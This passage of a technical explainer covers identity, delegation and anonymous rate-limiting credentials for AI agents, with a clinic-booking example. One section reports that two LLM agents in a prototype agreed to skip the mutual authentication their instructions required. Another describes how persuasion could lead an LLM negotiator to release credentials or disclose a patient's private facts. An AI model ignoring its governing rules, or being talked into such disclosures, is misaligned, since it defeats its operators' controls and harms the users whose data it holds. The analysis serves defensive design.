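Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a more complicated case, in which Alice wants a secret document from Bob and both are CIA agents. Each shows the agency credential only to another CIA agent, and Alice also requires the other agent to have a security clearance of level 2 or higher. Bob reveals his clearance only to people at level 3 or above, and Alice reveals hers only to CIA agents. These conditions create overlapping circular dependencies, so Alice and Bob cannot resolve them one at a time. Bob instead sends two envelopes together,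 one that opens with an agency credential and one that opens only with a high enough clearance. He learns nothing about Alice until she replies.

These tools work only if both sides have software that supports them and can detect a circle that an envelope can break. In 2005 Li and colleagues were still developing algorithms to recognise all such circles. The first step may also reveal information. If only insured patients send the text of an insurance statement, a clinic that receives one can guess that the sender is insured.

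### What a refusal gives away

This kind of guess is a general problem for trust negotiation. Researchers used to call a negotiation safe if every credential was unlocked when its holder sent it. Winsborough and Li showed in *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* (2004) that people can follow this rule and still reveal what they want to hide.

In their example, Bob has a certificate of low income from the US tax authority and shows it only to registered nonprofits. Alice has no such certificate. Both visit SwampLand.com, a property website, which asks them to prove that they have a low income, although it has no good reason to. Bob's software replies that the site must first prove it is a nonprofit. Alice's software has no policy for a credential she doesn't have, so it ends the negotiation. SwampLand.com can now infer, without seeing any credentials, that Bob has a low income and that Alice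 has no certificate of one. In the clinic example, the agent reveals information about itself in the same way when it asks for a licence in the third message of the parsimonious negotiation.

Bob's software could pretend that he has no certificate and hope that the other side proves its nonprofit status anyway. But then Bob would also get no help from genuine nonprofits that were waiting for him to ask.

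The remedy is an acknowledgement policy, which states what the other side must prove before a person will discuss an attribute. The policy applies to the attribute rather than to a credential, so Alice can have one for low income even though she has no certificate. Both now reply that SwampLand.com must first prove it is a nonprofit, and the site learns only that both consider their income private.

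Winsborough and Li also give a formal definition of safety. Let M be an adversary, including all the identities it controls and every credential it could use. Let U be the set of attributes M is not entitled to discuss because it doesn't meet their acknowledgement policies. Take any two negotiators with the same key and policies, whose credentials differ only in those that prove something in U. A strategy is safe if M gets the same replies from both, whatever sequence of messages it sends. If the strategy involves chance, each possible series of replies must have the same probability with both negotiators.

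Weaker definitions that seem reasonable can still let M learn too much about Bob. If a strategy only had to stop M from establishing whether Bob has any single attribute, M could still learn that he works for either the CIA or the NSA, as long as it couldn't tell which. A definition could also require that M never be able to rule out any combination of attributes. But M might still exclude every common set of credentials that would give Bob a certain combination, leaving only a very rare set. M would then know that Bob almost certainly lacks that combination.

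The eager strategy passes the strict test because when an eager negotiator doesn't send a credential, the other side can't tell whether it is locked or doesn't exist. But the eager agent in the clinic example also handed over a disability certificate that nobody needed. A safe strategy in this sense enforces people's policies, but it doesn't protect them if those policies are too generous. In the 2006 journal version, Winsborough and Li call the eager strategy impractical for many scenarios because it isn't focused on relevant credentials. They prove the safety of another family of strategies, in which negotiators use acknowledgement policies to keep the negotiation to relevant credentials.

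Other researchers objected that people with nothing to hide won't bother with acknowledgement policies, which casts suspicion on those who do. Winsborough and Li reply that whoever defines an attribute, such as the tax authority for low income, should also publish a recommended policy for it. Software could fetch this policy and apply it by default, so changing it would take deliberate effort. This was optimistic in 2006, when it required millions of people to have suitable software. It is more plausible for AI agents, because an operator that runs thousands of identical copies can give them all the same policies.

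### Admission without a penalty

Negotiation helps protect the clinic from the dishonest agents that reserved 40 slots under invented names. Each booking now needs a key that an insurer has vouched for. Because an ordinary credential shows the same key every time, the clinic can also limit each key to one slot.

The negotiation ends when the clinic grants the booking. If an insured patient's agent books a slot and nobody turns up, the protocol penalizes no one. The clinic could refuse the key used for the booking in future or complain to the insurer, but whether this hurts the patient depends on arrangements outside the negotiation. Negotiation alone therefore provides no accountability in Feigenbaum and colleagues' sense, because it includes no punishment.

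Credentials are also badly suited to recording misconduct. Winsborough and colleagues require that showing more credentials never reduce what a visitor may do, because visitors choose which ones to show. A patient who had made 40 false bookings would not show a credential that said so. The clinic could instead demand a recent statement that the patient has no complaints against them, but some issuer would then have to collect complaints and keep renewing these statements.

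Both sides also have to accept an issuer, or at least the first link in a chain of issuers. This is fairly easy for insurance, since clinics already deal with insurers. It is harder for credentials about agents themselves, such as who runs an agent. In August 2026, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues reported in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, that the technical standards for such credentials were mature but that no widely trusted issuer existed. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to do so for agents they don't control. People who host their own agents have no comparable issuer.

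Reid and colleagues compare the situation with web encryption before Let's Encrypt, an organisation that automatically issues free certificates, which websites need for encrypted connections. Its certificates became almost universal. They see no single party with the standing or funding to do the same for agents. They suggest that a standards body could do this with government money, but none has.

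Certifying agents is harder than the comparison with Let's Encrypt suggests. Let's Encrypt certifies that an applicant controls a web address, which a program can test in seconds. A similar service could easily certify that an agent controls a key, but the clinic would learn almost nothing from that. It wants to know who will answer for the agent, which no quick automatic test can establish. It may be better to start by certifying facts about the principal, because insurers, employers and universities already know many of them and would only have to agree to sign them.

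### A design that assumes the issuer exists

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) describes a design with a layer called trust negotiation. It assumes that the missing issuer exists, in the form of a Global Agent Registry that every party trusts. The registry could be one central service or a federation of several. It signs each agent's identity card, which records the agent's developer, code, operator and setting, and the upper limit on what the agent may ever do.

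When two agents meet, they check each other's cards with the registry and exchange signed random numbers to prove that they hold the matching keys. They then calculate what the session allows:

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_A ∩ S_B)

S_A and S_B are the permissions on the two cards, S_policy is what the responding agent's own rules allow, and ∩ keeps only what the sets share. Suppose the patient's agent may read appointment slots, book and pay, while the clinic's agent may read slots, book, cancel and open patient files. The overlap is reading slots and booking. If the clinic's rules let agents from unfamiliar developers only read slots, a patient's agent from such a developer cannot book. Because the calculation can only narrow permissions, a careless rule at the clinic cannot give an agent more than its card permits.

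This is a sensible way to limit damage, but it has little to do with the idea from 2000, in which each side releases credentials step by step as the other proves more. Here, any party can look up an agent's card, and a service can filter visitors by operator, so an agent reveals a good deal about itself before the other party has shown that it can be trusted.

The exchange of random numbers, as Zou and colleagues describe it, also has a weakness because each side signs a number it picked itself instead of one the other side sent. A dishonest clinic could therefore forward the agent's number and signature to another service and pose as the agent until the number expires after 60 seconds, unless services share a list of used numbers. Having each side also sign the other's number and name would fix this.

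Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave benchmarks and deployment experience to later publications. Their security analysis assumes that the registry is honest and that nobody has stolen its main signing key. InterSAGE is therefore a proposal for what to build once a common issuer exists, and it contains no evidence that one will exist.

### A negotiator that can be talked round

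*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, November 2025) reports tests of a prototype with two simulated organisations, each with two agents. Every agent had a decentralised identifier, which its holder creates without asking an authority and whose public key others can look up in a shared ledger. Every agent also had verifiable credentials, which are signed statements in a standard format. In each organisation, one agent issued credentials to the second, which used them to authenticate itself to an unfamiliar agent from the other organisation.

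A language model ran the procedure by following steps in its instructions, while separate tools did the signing and checking. For each model, the researchers ran the internal procedure 100 times in each organisation and the exchange between organisations 10 times. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed the exchange between organisations nearly every time. They also did well inside one organisation but usually failed inside the other, partly because of how that organisation's software connected the model to its tools. Their instructions were largely the same in both.

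Most of the failures were mundane. Agents forgot data they had already received, or waited forever for a message that wasn't coming. Several times a model misspelled an attribute or otherwise changed a credential while passing it on, which invalidated the signature. Ordinary code can copy a credential without errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the completion rates are of limited interest now.

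In one run, an agent requesting a credential failed to complete mutual authentication with the issuing agent. The two agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough and went ahead with issuing the credential, even though their instructions required authentication in both directions. This shows that two language models can agree to ignore a rule meant to govern their negotiation. It is little evidence of how often a determined adversary would succeed, because it happened only once in several hundred runs and nobody had tried to trick the agents.

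Research on debates between agents suggests that deliberate persuasion would work more often. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive adversary cut a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer. But those agents were debating answers to questions, not deciding whether to release a private document.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have fixed code handle credentials, but the model would still decide, under privacy policies, whether to share them. This would prevent spelling mistakes but leave the most sensitive decision to the model, which others can persuade. The design from 2000 is safer in this respect because a separate program holds the credentials and releases one only when the other side has met its policy. If the patient's agent worked this way, a fake clinic that persuaded the language model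 it was licensed and the matter was urgent still wouldn't get the proof of insurance.

The model can also reveal facts without using any credential. If its instructions mention the patient's addiction, a friendly question about the reason for the visit may lead it to disclose this. Even when the model refuses to answer, it may word the refusal differently if it has information about a diagnosis, and Winsborough and Li's definition rules out any such difference. The only dependable protection is to keep the fact from the model altogether. Separate software can hold an insurance number until a licensed clinic asks for it, but withholding the addiction is much harder because the agent needs that information to choose the right clinic.

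## How an unknown agent can show who sent it

Proof of insurance shows the clinic that an insured person is involved somehow. It doesn't show which program is presenting the proof, who runs that program or whether the patient sent it. A service that asks an unfamiliar agent to identify itself could want any of four answers:

- the software, meaning the product that is calling, such as the patient's assistant app;
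- the operator, such as the company that runs the app;
- the instance, meaning the one running copy that made this request;
- the principal, here the patient.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four identities that overlap with these, but they leave out the operator, who is often the only party the clinic could write to.

Knowing one answer doesn't give the clinic the others. Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun's software was OpenClaw, and he came close to identifying the instance because he could follow that one agent for 59 hours, but he still couldn't find the person behind it.

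### A signature for the platform

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signing automated web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the main text, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). A working group took up the draft on 1 September, according to the IETF's record (2026).

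The operator publishes a public key at a web address. Its agents add that address to each request, with a signature and an expiry time. The service fetches the key, checks the signature and can then log, limit or block requests that carry that address. The operator and the service need no earlier contact.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the message, though somebody else may have copied it and sent it again. If the key is in the location that the standard reserves on each domain, the domain's owner vouches for it. The clinic has then identified a platform, and it knows the operator if it knows who owns the domain. The current draft of Web Bot Auth doesn't support South's description of it, in the OpenID Foundation's 2025 analysis, as a way for a platform to prove that it is a responsible actor. Meunier and Major write that a signature doesn't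 establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They want to help honest clients that want websites to recognise them, and they accept that a dishonest client can abandon its address and set up another.

A new domain costs about $10, and a new address on an existing domain may cost nothing. Blocking an address therefore hurts a company with a record of ten thousand orderly bookings, but hardly affects someone who set the address up this morning to make 40 false bookings.

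An operator's signature does not identify the instance or the principal, partly by design. Thousands of copies can sign with one operator's key, so the patient's agent and a dishonest agent on the same platform may look identical. Meunier and Major advise against using keys that belong to individual people, because websites could use them to track those people.

The signature can also be weak evidence of what an agent asked for. A minimal signature covers the clinic's web address and the location of the key, but not the page or the contents of the form. Until it expires, anyone who has a copy can attach it to a different request to the same clinic. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, so a signature could remain valid for most of a day after a 90-second agent has finished. The clinic can ask for a signature that also covers the page, a digest of the form and a one-time number. Without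 the digest, the clinic couldn't show later that the agent had asked for Thursday and not Friday.

### An identifier for one running copy

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers for instances, defining an instance as the model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Each instance's agent ID would contain a unique identifier and perhaps other information, such as certificates about the tools the instance can use. The clinic could then stop one misbehaving instance without blocking the rest.

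A short-lived agent's identifier is of little use after the visit unless it leads to something that lasts, because the service will never see the agent again. An ID could connect the agent to sub-agents that it created to split up a harmful task, or to its principal. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for the link to a principal, in which somebody authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to the number plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. As with number plates, the identity doesn't have to be visible to everyone who meets the agent.

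Chan and colleagues present this as a research direction, not a working system. Agent IDs help only if services recognise them, and they could help attackers pick out valuable targets. An ID also needs cryptographic protection, or any agent could copy another's. A simple option is to use a fresh public key as the ID, which the principal can then sign.

### A delegation credential, step by step

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, focus on the principal, the specific person an agent acts for. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, who the agent's principal is and that this person granted the permissions the agent is using. Their design extends OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another.

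An earlier version of the paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), divides the information among three signed tokens. One describes the person and comes from an identity provider, a company that has verified who they are. Another describes the agent. The person signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

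A simpler version, in which the provider signs for the patient, shows the essential steps. Suppose the provider is the patient's insurer:

1. At 9:00 the assistant app starts an agent, which generates a new key pair.
2. The patient, already logged in with the insurer, approves the task. The insurer signs a credential that contains the agent's public key, the permitted actions (read free slots and book one appointment) and an expiry time of 9:05.
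3. The agent finds the clinic and receives a random number from it. It asks for Thursday at 10:20, signs the whole request together with the clinic's address and the random number, and attaches the credential.
4. The clinic checks the insurer's signature on the credential. It then takes the agent's public key from the credential and checks the signature on the request. It also checks that the credential permits booking and that 9:05 hasn't passed.
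5. The clinic books the slot and keeps the credential and the signed request.

The agent doesn't need to enrol at the clinic because it brings its own public key, already signed by someone the clinic trusts. The clinic needs only the insurer's public key, which works for every agent the insurer's customers will ever start. The agent also signs its request, because otherwise anyone who copied the credential could use it.

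The stored record is much better evidence than an ordinary log entry, because the clinic could not have produced either signature. The record shows that the insurer authorised a key and that someone with the matching private key asked for the Thursday slot, but it doesn't show that the patient wanted that slot.

If the patient's phone signs the delegation, as South and colleagues propose, the record contains a signature that the insurer can't produce with its own key. But people who start dozens of agents a day won't read every approval request, and South warns that they will begin approving them by reflex. If the provider signs automatically under a standing policy, people aren't interrupted, but the clinic has only the provider's claim that the patient agreed.

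Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, is designed to preserve more of what the user wanted. The user signs an intent mandate, which records the original instruction, and later a cart mandate, which approves a particular purchase. If the user authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can generate the cart mandate itself once the user's conditions are met. The cart mandate is then evidence of what the agent did and adds little about what the user wanted.

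A checkable limit could also matter in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably believed the principal had authorised. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances. If the clinic accepts six bookings on a credential that permits one, for example, it will probably struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the patient had authorised all six.

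### What the clinic still takes on trust

The insurer now handles enrolment, and in South and colleagues' design the user also registers each agent with the identity provider. A vendor could automatically register each agent in the background when creating it, so registration need not delay an agent that lives for 90 seconds.

The clinic must recognise the insurer's key and trust the insurer to check people properly, because a signature doesn't show how careful the checks were. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. It often did not make the checks it claimed to, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from being certified. An issuer that earns a fee for each agent credential could attract untrustworthy customers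 in the same way.

Unlike with Web Bot Auth, the clinic doesn't have to trust the operator to identify the principal. But the operator's machines hold the agent's private key, so the operator could use it for anything the credential permits until 9:05.

Both sides also need to understand the permissions the same way. A clinic's software can enforce "book one appointment" but not a vague instruction like "find me something sensible this week". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's instruction into structured rules for the user to correct and approve, though they acknowledge that the translation may be unreliable. They prefer limits on resources, such as which files or databases an agent may open, because software can enforce these even if someone tricks the agent.

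Identity providers can also learn a lot about people. If the clinic contacts the insurer to validate each token, the insurer finds out that its customer's agent visited an addiction clinic. The clinic can avoid this by checking each token's signature with a public key it already has. South and colleagues list the concentration of private data as a limitation of OpenID Connect and mention verifiable credentials, which need no central provider, as an alternative.

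### Sub-agents with less authority

An agent often creates other agents to do parts of its task. The patient's agent might start three sub-agents to search clinics in different districts and a fourth to make the booking. Each sub-agent needs its own authority, which the patient's agent can grant by signing a further credential.

Suppose link *i* in the resulting chain contains a public key K_i, a set of permitted actions S_i and an expiry time T_i. The insurer signs link 1, and the holder of each key signs the next link. If the agent at the end of the chain asks for action *a* at time *t*, the clinic checks every signature and then requires that

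a ∈ S_1 ∩ S_2 ∩ … ∩ S_n and t ≤ min(T_1, T_2, …, T_n).

The insurer's link permits reading slots and booking until 9:05. The search agent's link permits only reading slots, and only until 9:02. If the search agent tries to book, the clinic refuses because booking isn't in S_2. If it creates its own sub-agent and writes "cancel appointments" into the third link, that permission has no effect because the earlier links don't contain it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, likewise requires services to validate the entire chain and forbids anyone to delegate more than they hold.

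However, narrowing the set of permitted actions doesn't limit how many times they are performed. The patient's agent may book one appointment, and it can pass exactly that permission to 40 sub-agents without widening it. If each goes to a different clinic, all 40 clinics see a valid chain. If they all go to the same clinic, it can see that every chain starts with the same link and refuse all but one booking. With the original false bookings, the clinic couldn't tell that the 40 agents belonged together. South recommends limiting the number of operations, but somebody would have to keep count across clinics.

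An agent can create a narrower link in two main ways. With OAuth Token Exchange, it asks a central server for a more restricted token. The server keeps control, but every sub-agent has to wait for it. With the token formats Macaroons and Biscuits, the holder adds restrictions itself, offline, which suits agents that live for milliseconds but makes it harder to cancel a chain. Macaroons are a poor fit for strangers because checking one requires the issuer's secret, whereas anyone with the issuer's public key can check a Biscuit.

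### Chains that stop short of a person

An operator might save effort by giving all its sub-agents the same key. The search agents' link permits reading and the booking agent's link permits booking, but both name the same public key. A search agent that obtains a copy of the booking link can therefore use it to make bookings, despite the limit in its own link. The clinic also can't tell from the signatures which sub-agent made a booking, and refusing the key would block all of them. The operator's logs may still distinguish the sub-agents, but the clinic would have to ask for those logs and trust them.

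Many organisations run their agents on shared API keys, so a chain may begin with a key instead of a person. An API key identifies a customer account, and anyone who knows the key can use it. If the first link says only "someone using account 8812", the clinic may be able to reach the company that owns the account, but not the employee or customer who gave the instruction. That may be enough if the law makes the company pay, but the clinic learns very little if a stranger opened the account with a prepaid card.

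Even a good chain can be replaced by an API key before a request reaches an older service. South recommends gateways that exchange a detailed agent credential for the simple API key that an older system accepts. This lets old and new systems work together, but the older system never receives the chain. Its log shows the gateway's key, and only the gateway has a record of the agent and the principal. The Model Context Protocol had a similar gap when South wrote. It standardised how an agent authenticates to a server, but not how that server then authenticates to another platform on the agent's behalf.

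Sometimes an agent has no single person to name. If six colleagues direct one agent in a shared chat, each may have different permissions, and the agent may combine their instructions. South found no popular protocol that supports this.

### How OAuth admits software it has not seen

OAuth is the common standard for giving one program limited access to an account at another service. Suppose a user wants a calendar app to read their flights from an airline. The app sends the user to the airline's authorisation server, where they log in and approve the request without revealing their password to the app. The server sends a one-time code to the app's redirect address, and the app exchanges the code for an access token.

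The server normally needs details about the app in advance. It has to show the user a name to approve, and it has to check that the redirect address is genuine, so that an attacker can't have the code sent to their own address. Developers traditionally registered their software with each service by hand, which doesn't work when an agent may discover a service a second before using it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, supports three registration methods. Software should use details registered by hand if it has them, and otherwise a client ID metadata document. It should use dynamic registration only if the server doesn't support such documents. The specification now deprecates dynamic registration, the instant sign-up that South called a critical security flaw, but keeps it for older servers. In September, WorkOS (2026), which sells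 login software, described this revision as current.

With a metadata document, the software's identifier is itself a web address:

1. The assistant app's maker publishes a short file at that address, containing the address, the app's name and its permitted redirect addresses.
2. The app gives the address to the clinic's authorisation server as its identifier.
3. The server fetches the file, checks that the address inside it matches exactly and checks the redirect address against the list. It may also refuse domains that its own policy doesn't allow.
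4. The user logs in, sees the app's name and approves, and the server issues the code.

The same address works at every server, so the app has nothing to register. From the address, the clinic can learn about the software, and about the operator if the software's maker also runs it. Even this evidence can be weak, because the specification lets software use a key to prove that it owns the address but doesn't require one. The specification's example file has no such key and specifies that codes be sent to the user's own computer, where another program could give the same address and pass itself off as the app.

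The procedure also requires the user to log in. It lets the clinic accept software it has never seen, but our patient has no account there, so the clinic's server would have to accept a login or a credential from somewhere else, such as the insurer. Client metadata therefore addresses the first-contact problem for the software, while delegation credentials address it for the user.

An OAuth draft on identity chaining covers some of the missing part by carrying identity and permissions from one organisation's authorisation server to another's, but the organisations still need a reason to trust each other's servers. The IETF's write-up of the draft for its steering group reports strong support and many implementations. Metadata documents are at an earlier stage. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted them in October 2025 (IETF, 2025), and Parecki and Smith (2026) published a revision of *OAuth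 Client ID Metadata Document* in July 2026. The Model Context Protocol already relies on these documents, though its specification links to the October version.

Standards for longer delegation chains are less developed. An OAuth token can already name the user and the agent acting for them, and can list a series of agents. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that this list doesn't record what each agent was allowed to do, and that the authorisation server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the agents that delegated. They propose a separate record for every step. Prasad and colleagues (2026) have a competing draft with several versions that balance accountability and privacy differently, because a fully visible chain also shows the clinic everyone who took part.

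In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) try to use existing standards instead of new ones. The IETF now lists their draft as replaced by one from its working group on workload identity. Notes from a June IETF meeting on OAuth (2026) sort through the overlapping agent proposals and include the question "Is it way too early?"

For now, many developers use their own formats. *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), another proposal, warns that services therefore can't reliably determine which principal authorised a request, which agent is presenting it or whether to trust a chain from another organisation. The clinic could agree on a format with the assistant app's operator, but would have to do so before the agent's first visit.

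## Limiting an agent without knowing who it is

A delegation chain can identify who sent an agent, but the agent may have to present it to many clinics. An agent looking for addiction treatment might ask a dozen clinics about free slots and book at one. The other eleven don't need the patient's name. They mainly need to stop any one person from using up their capacity, and they can do that with anonymous credentials. An anonymous credential lets its holder prove a fact, such as having insurance or being within a weekly limit, without revealing who they are.

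### Anonymous and pseudonymous visitors

A visitor is pseudonymous if the clinic can recognise them when they return but doesn't know their name. The patient's public key in a trust negotiation is a pseudonym, and it is the same at every clinic.

A visitor is anonymous if the clinic can't even tell whether two visits came from the same person. Cryptographers call this property unlinkability. How much it protects the visitor depends on how many people the visitor could be. If only 12 customers of a small insurer hold its anonymous credentials, a clinic that sees one of those credentials can narrow the visitor down to those 12 people.

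A pseudonym can also be limited to one clinic and one week. The clinic can then recognise a visitor who returns later that week, but not one who returns the next month, and two clinics cannot tell from their pseudonyms whether they saw the same visitor.

The credential does not hide what the agent reveals in other ways. The clinic still sees a network address, and a booking form asks for contact details, so the patient is anonymous to the clinic that gets the booking only until the agent fills in the form. The credential protects the patient at the other eleven clinics, and it lets all twelve enforce a limit without trusting the names that agents type in.

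### How to sign something unseen

The basic tool is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s for untraceable payments. The signer signs a number without seeing it, and can't recognise it later.

The RSA version needs only a little algebra. The insurer's toy key from the envelope example has n = 33, e = 3 and private exponent d = 7. All calculations use remainders after division by 33. Raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives back the original number.

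1. **Blind.** The patient's phone picks a random token, m = 5, and a random blinding number, r = 2. It sends m·r^e = 5·8 = 40, which leaves 7.
2. **Sign.** The insurer checks that this customer is entitled to a token and computes 7^7, which leaves 28.
3. **Unblind.** The phone divides by r and gets 28 / 2 = 14.
4. **Verify.** The clinic receives the token 5 and the signature 14. It computes 14^3 = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

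This works because (m·r^e)^d equals m^d·r. Dividing by r leaves m^d, which is the insurer's ordinary signature on m.

The insurer saw only the number 7, which fits other tokens equally well. If the token had been 2 and the blinding number 26, the phone would also have sent 7. The insurer therefore can't work out which token it signed, however much computing power it has. It also can't check what it is signing, so it has to reserve this key for a single purpose, and a signature made with the key means only "one token for an insured customer".

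### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass, a published IETF standard, turns blind signatures into single-use tokens for websites. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how a website could use it to limit the users of an AI platform. Applied to the clinic, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The patient logs in to the assistant app. The app is the attester, and confirms to an issuer that this user may have, say, 100 tokens an hour.
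2. For each token, the patient's phone generates a random 32-byte value, blinds it, has the issuer sign it and unblinds the result.
3. The app starts an agent and gives it some of the tokens.
4. The agent attaches one token to each request. The clinic checks the issuer's signature and refuses the token if it has seen the random value before.

The random value is a nullifier, because it reveals that a token has been spent twice without revealing who spent it. The agent doesn't have to enrol at the clinic, and the phone can collect tokens hours in advance, so even a very short-lived agent can use them. The app has a reason to enforce the limit strictly, since an issuer can stop trusting a platform that lets its users have too many tokens.

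Cloudflare states that nobody, including the attester and the issuer, can tell which user received a given token. This holds only if the user's own device does the blinding. If the operator's servers generate the tokens and run the agent, the operator can see where each token goes, and the patient is anonymous only to the clinic and the issuer.

Issuing the tokens also uses a lot of data. With numbers of a realistic size, the phone sends 256 bytes for each token and the issuer returns 256, about 0.5 KB in total. An agent that makes 1,000 requests therefore needs to exchange about 500 KB to get its tokens before it makes the first request. Cloudflare calls this manageable but not ideal.

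Two other limits matter more for accountability. An agent needs separate tokens for each clinic, because two clinics that received the same token could compare their lists, find the same random value and know that they had the same visitor. Nobody can cancel an issued token without retiring the issuer's key, which also cancels everyone else's tokens. If a request turns out to be part of an attack, the clinic can block it, but the attacker still has the other 99 tokens.

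### A fixed number of uses, or a hidden balance

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) are a proposed kind of credential that an agent obtains once and can use a fixed number of times. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies that no use can be linked to another or to the moment when the agent obtained the credential. An agent can make all its uses at the same time. It can also use one credential up to the limit at each service that is able to check it. A service can't cancel an ARC credential, so an attacker can always use it up to the limit.

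Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) instead contain a balance that the service can't see. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe a system in which the holder spends some credits and gets anonymous change. Suppose the clinic has issued a credential with 10 credits and charges 4 for a booking:

1. The agent reveals the credential's nullifier. It proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid credential with this nullifier and at least 4 credits.
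2. The clinic checks the proof and makes sure that the nullifier is new. The old credential is now worthless.
3. The clinic signs a replacement for the remaining balance. It sees neither the balance nor the new nullifier.
4. The agent now has a credential with 6 credits, which the clinic won't recognise next time.

To prove that it has enough credits, the agent shows that it can write its remaining balance in binary with a fixed number of digits, without revealing those digits. If it has 10 credits and spends 4, the remaining 6 is 0110 in four digits. An agent with only 3 credits would be left with −1, which can't be written as a sum of ones, twos, fours and eights.

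A blind signature alone couldn't do this, because the clinic would have to read the balance to update it. The clinic could then give one visitor an unusual balance, such as 7,413, and recognise them by it.

The clinic can charge more for suspicious requests than for ordinary ones, or end the arrangement by refusing to sign a replacement. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) point out in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* that the holder must also wait for each replacement before spending again. If a dishonest principal copies one credential to 40 agents, only the first to reach the clinic succeeds.

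If a short-lived agent shuts down before passing the replacement credential to the app, the rest of the balance is lost. Schlesinger and Meunier allow services to keep the replacement for late collection, but also to delete it after a while. The credential therefore has to belong to something that outlasts the agent, such as the app on the patient's phone.

The clinic learns that a booking was false only when nobody arrives on Thursday. If it has already signed a replacement credential by then, it can't find the credential that made the booking. It could instead withhold the replacement until the patient arrives. The patient's remaining credits would then work like a non-monetary deposit, though an honest patient couldn't use them at that clinic in the meantime.

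Cloudflare measured early versions of these systems. Its figures imply the following costs for 1,000 separate requests:

| | Blind RSA tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged to obtain them | 512 KB | 0.7 KB | 0.3 KB |
| Data exchanged to use them | 300 KB | 288 KB | 2,008 KB |
| Server computing time | 2.7 s | 0.7 s | 1.8 s |
| Many uses at once | yes | yes | no |
| Service can stop further use | no | no | yes |

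ACT needs about two and a half times as much data as blind tokens, so a service would choose it for the control it gives.

ARC is unlikely to go further at the IETF. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026) describes how Privacy Pass would use it, but the draft expired on 3 September. The working group had stopped work on it on 22 July, after failing to find an attractive version whose unlinkability would survive quantum computers. This weakness matters even before such computers exist, because someone could record visits now and link them later. ACT doesn't have it, since Schlesinger and Katz designed its unlinkability to hold against unlimited computing power.

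ACT is still at an early stage. Its two drafts were individual proposals, dated 13 February and due to expire on 17 August unless renewed, although newer drafts from July build on ACT. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, Schlesinger reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring ACT as a way to limit AI agents.

### One enrolment per clinic per week

Both ARC and ACT currently require the issuer and the service to share a secret key, so in practice the clinic or the company that hosts its website has to issue the credentials. The issuer needs a way to decide whether a stranger should get one and to detect whether the same stranger already got one earlier that day.

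A nullifier that depends on the clinic and the week can answer the second question. One simple way to compute it uses the toy numbers from Schnorr's protocol, with remainders after division by 23. The patient has a secret number, s = 7, and the insurer has signed a credential that contains it. A public rule turns the clinic's web address and the current week into a number, say h = 3. The nullifier is

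h^s = 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves 2.

The agent sends the nullifier, 2, and proves in zero knowledge that it used the secret inside a credential from the insurer. If the patient starts another agent and tries to enrol again that week, the nullifier is still 2, and the clinic refuses. At another clinic, the rule might give h = 4 and a nullifier of 8. At the first clinic next week, it might give h = 6 and a nullifier of 3. With realistically large numbers, nobody without the secret can tell that 2, 8 and 3 belong to the same patient.

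The insurer's signature is essential because an agent that chose its own secret could pick a new one for each attempt and enrol as often as it liked.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication at the clinic

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, combine a nullifier of this kind with a rate-limited credential. Their first version, from April, uses ARC. At the clinic, it would work like this:

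1. Some time before the booking, the insurer acts as attester. It signs an attestation for the patient, which the app stores.
2. The app starts an agent. The agent contacts the clinic, which asks for a credential.
3. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it has an attestation from the insurer, and sends the nullifier for this clinic and this week.
4. The clinic finds that the nullifier is new and issues an ARC credential for three requests.
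5. The agent books Thursday at 10:20 and attaches one of the three uses.

The general-purpose proof in step 3 takes a lot of computation, so the agent does it once and then uses the ARC credential, which takes much less. The attestation works at any number of clinics, and the insurer doesn't find out which ones.

If a dishonest patient starts 40 agents with the same attestation, they all produce the same nullifier. One of them gets a credential, and the clinic refuses the other 39. The 40 agents can share the three uses, so they can make at most three false bookings that week instead of 40.

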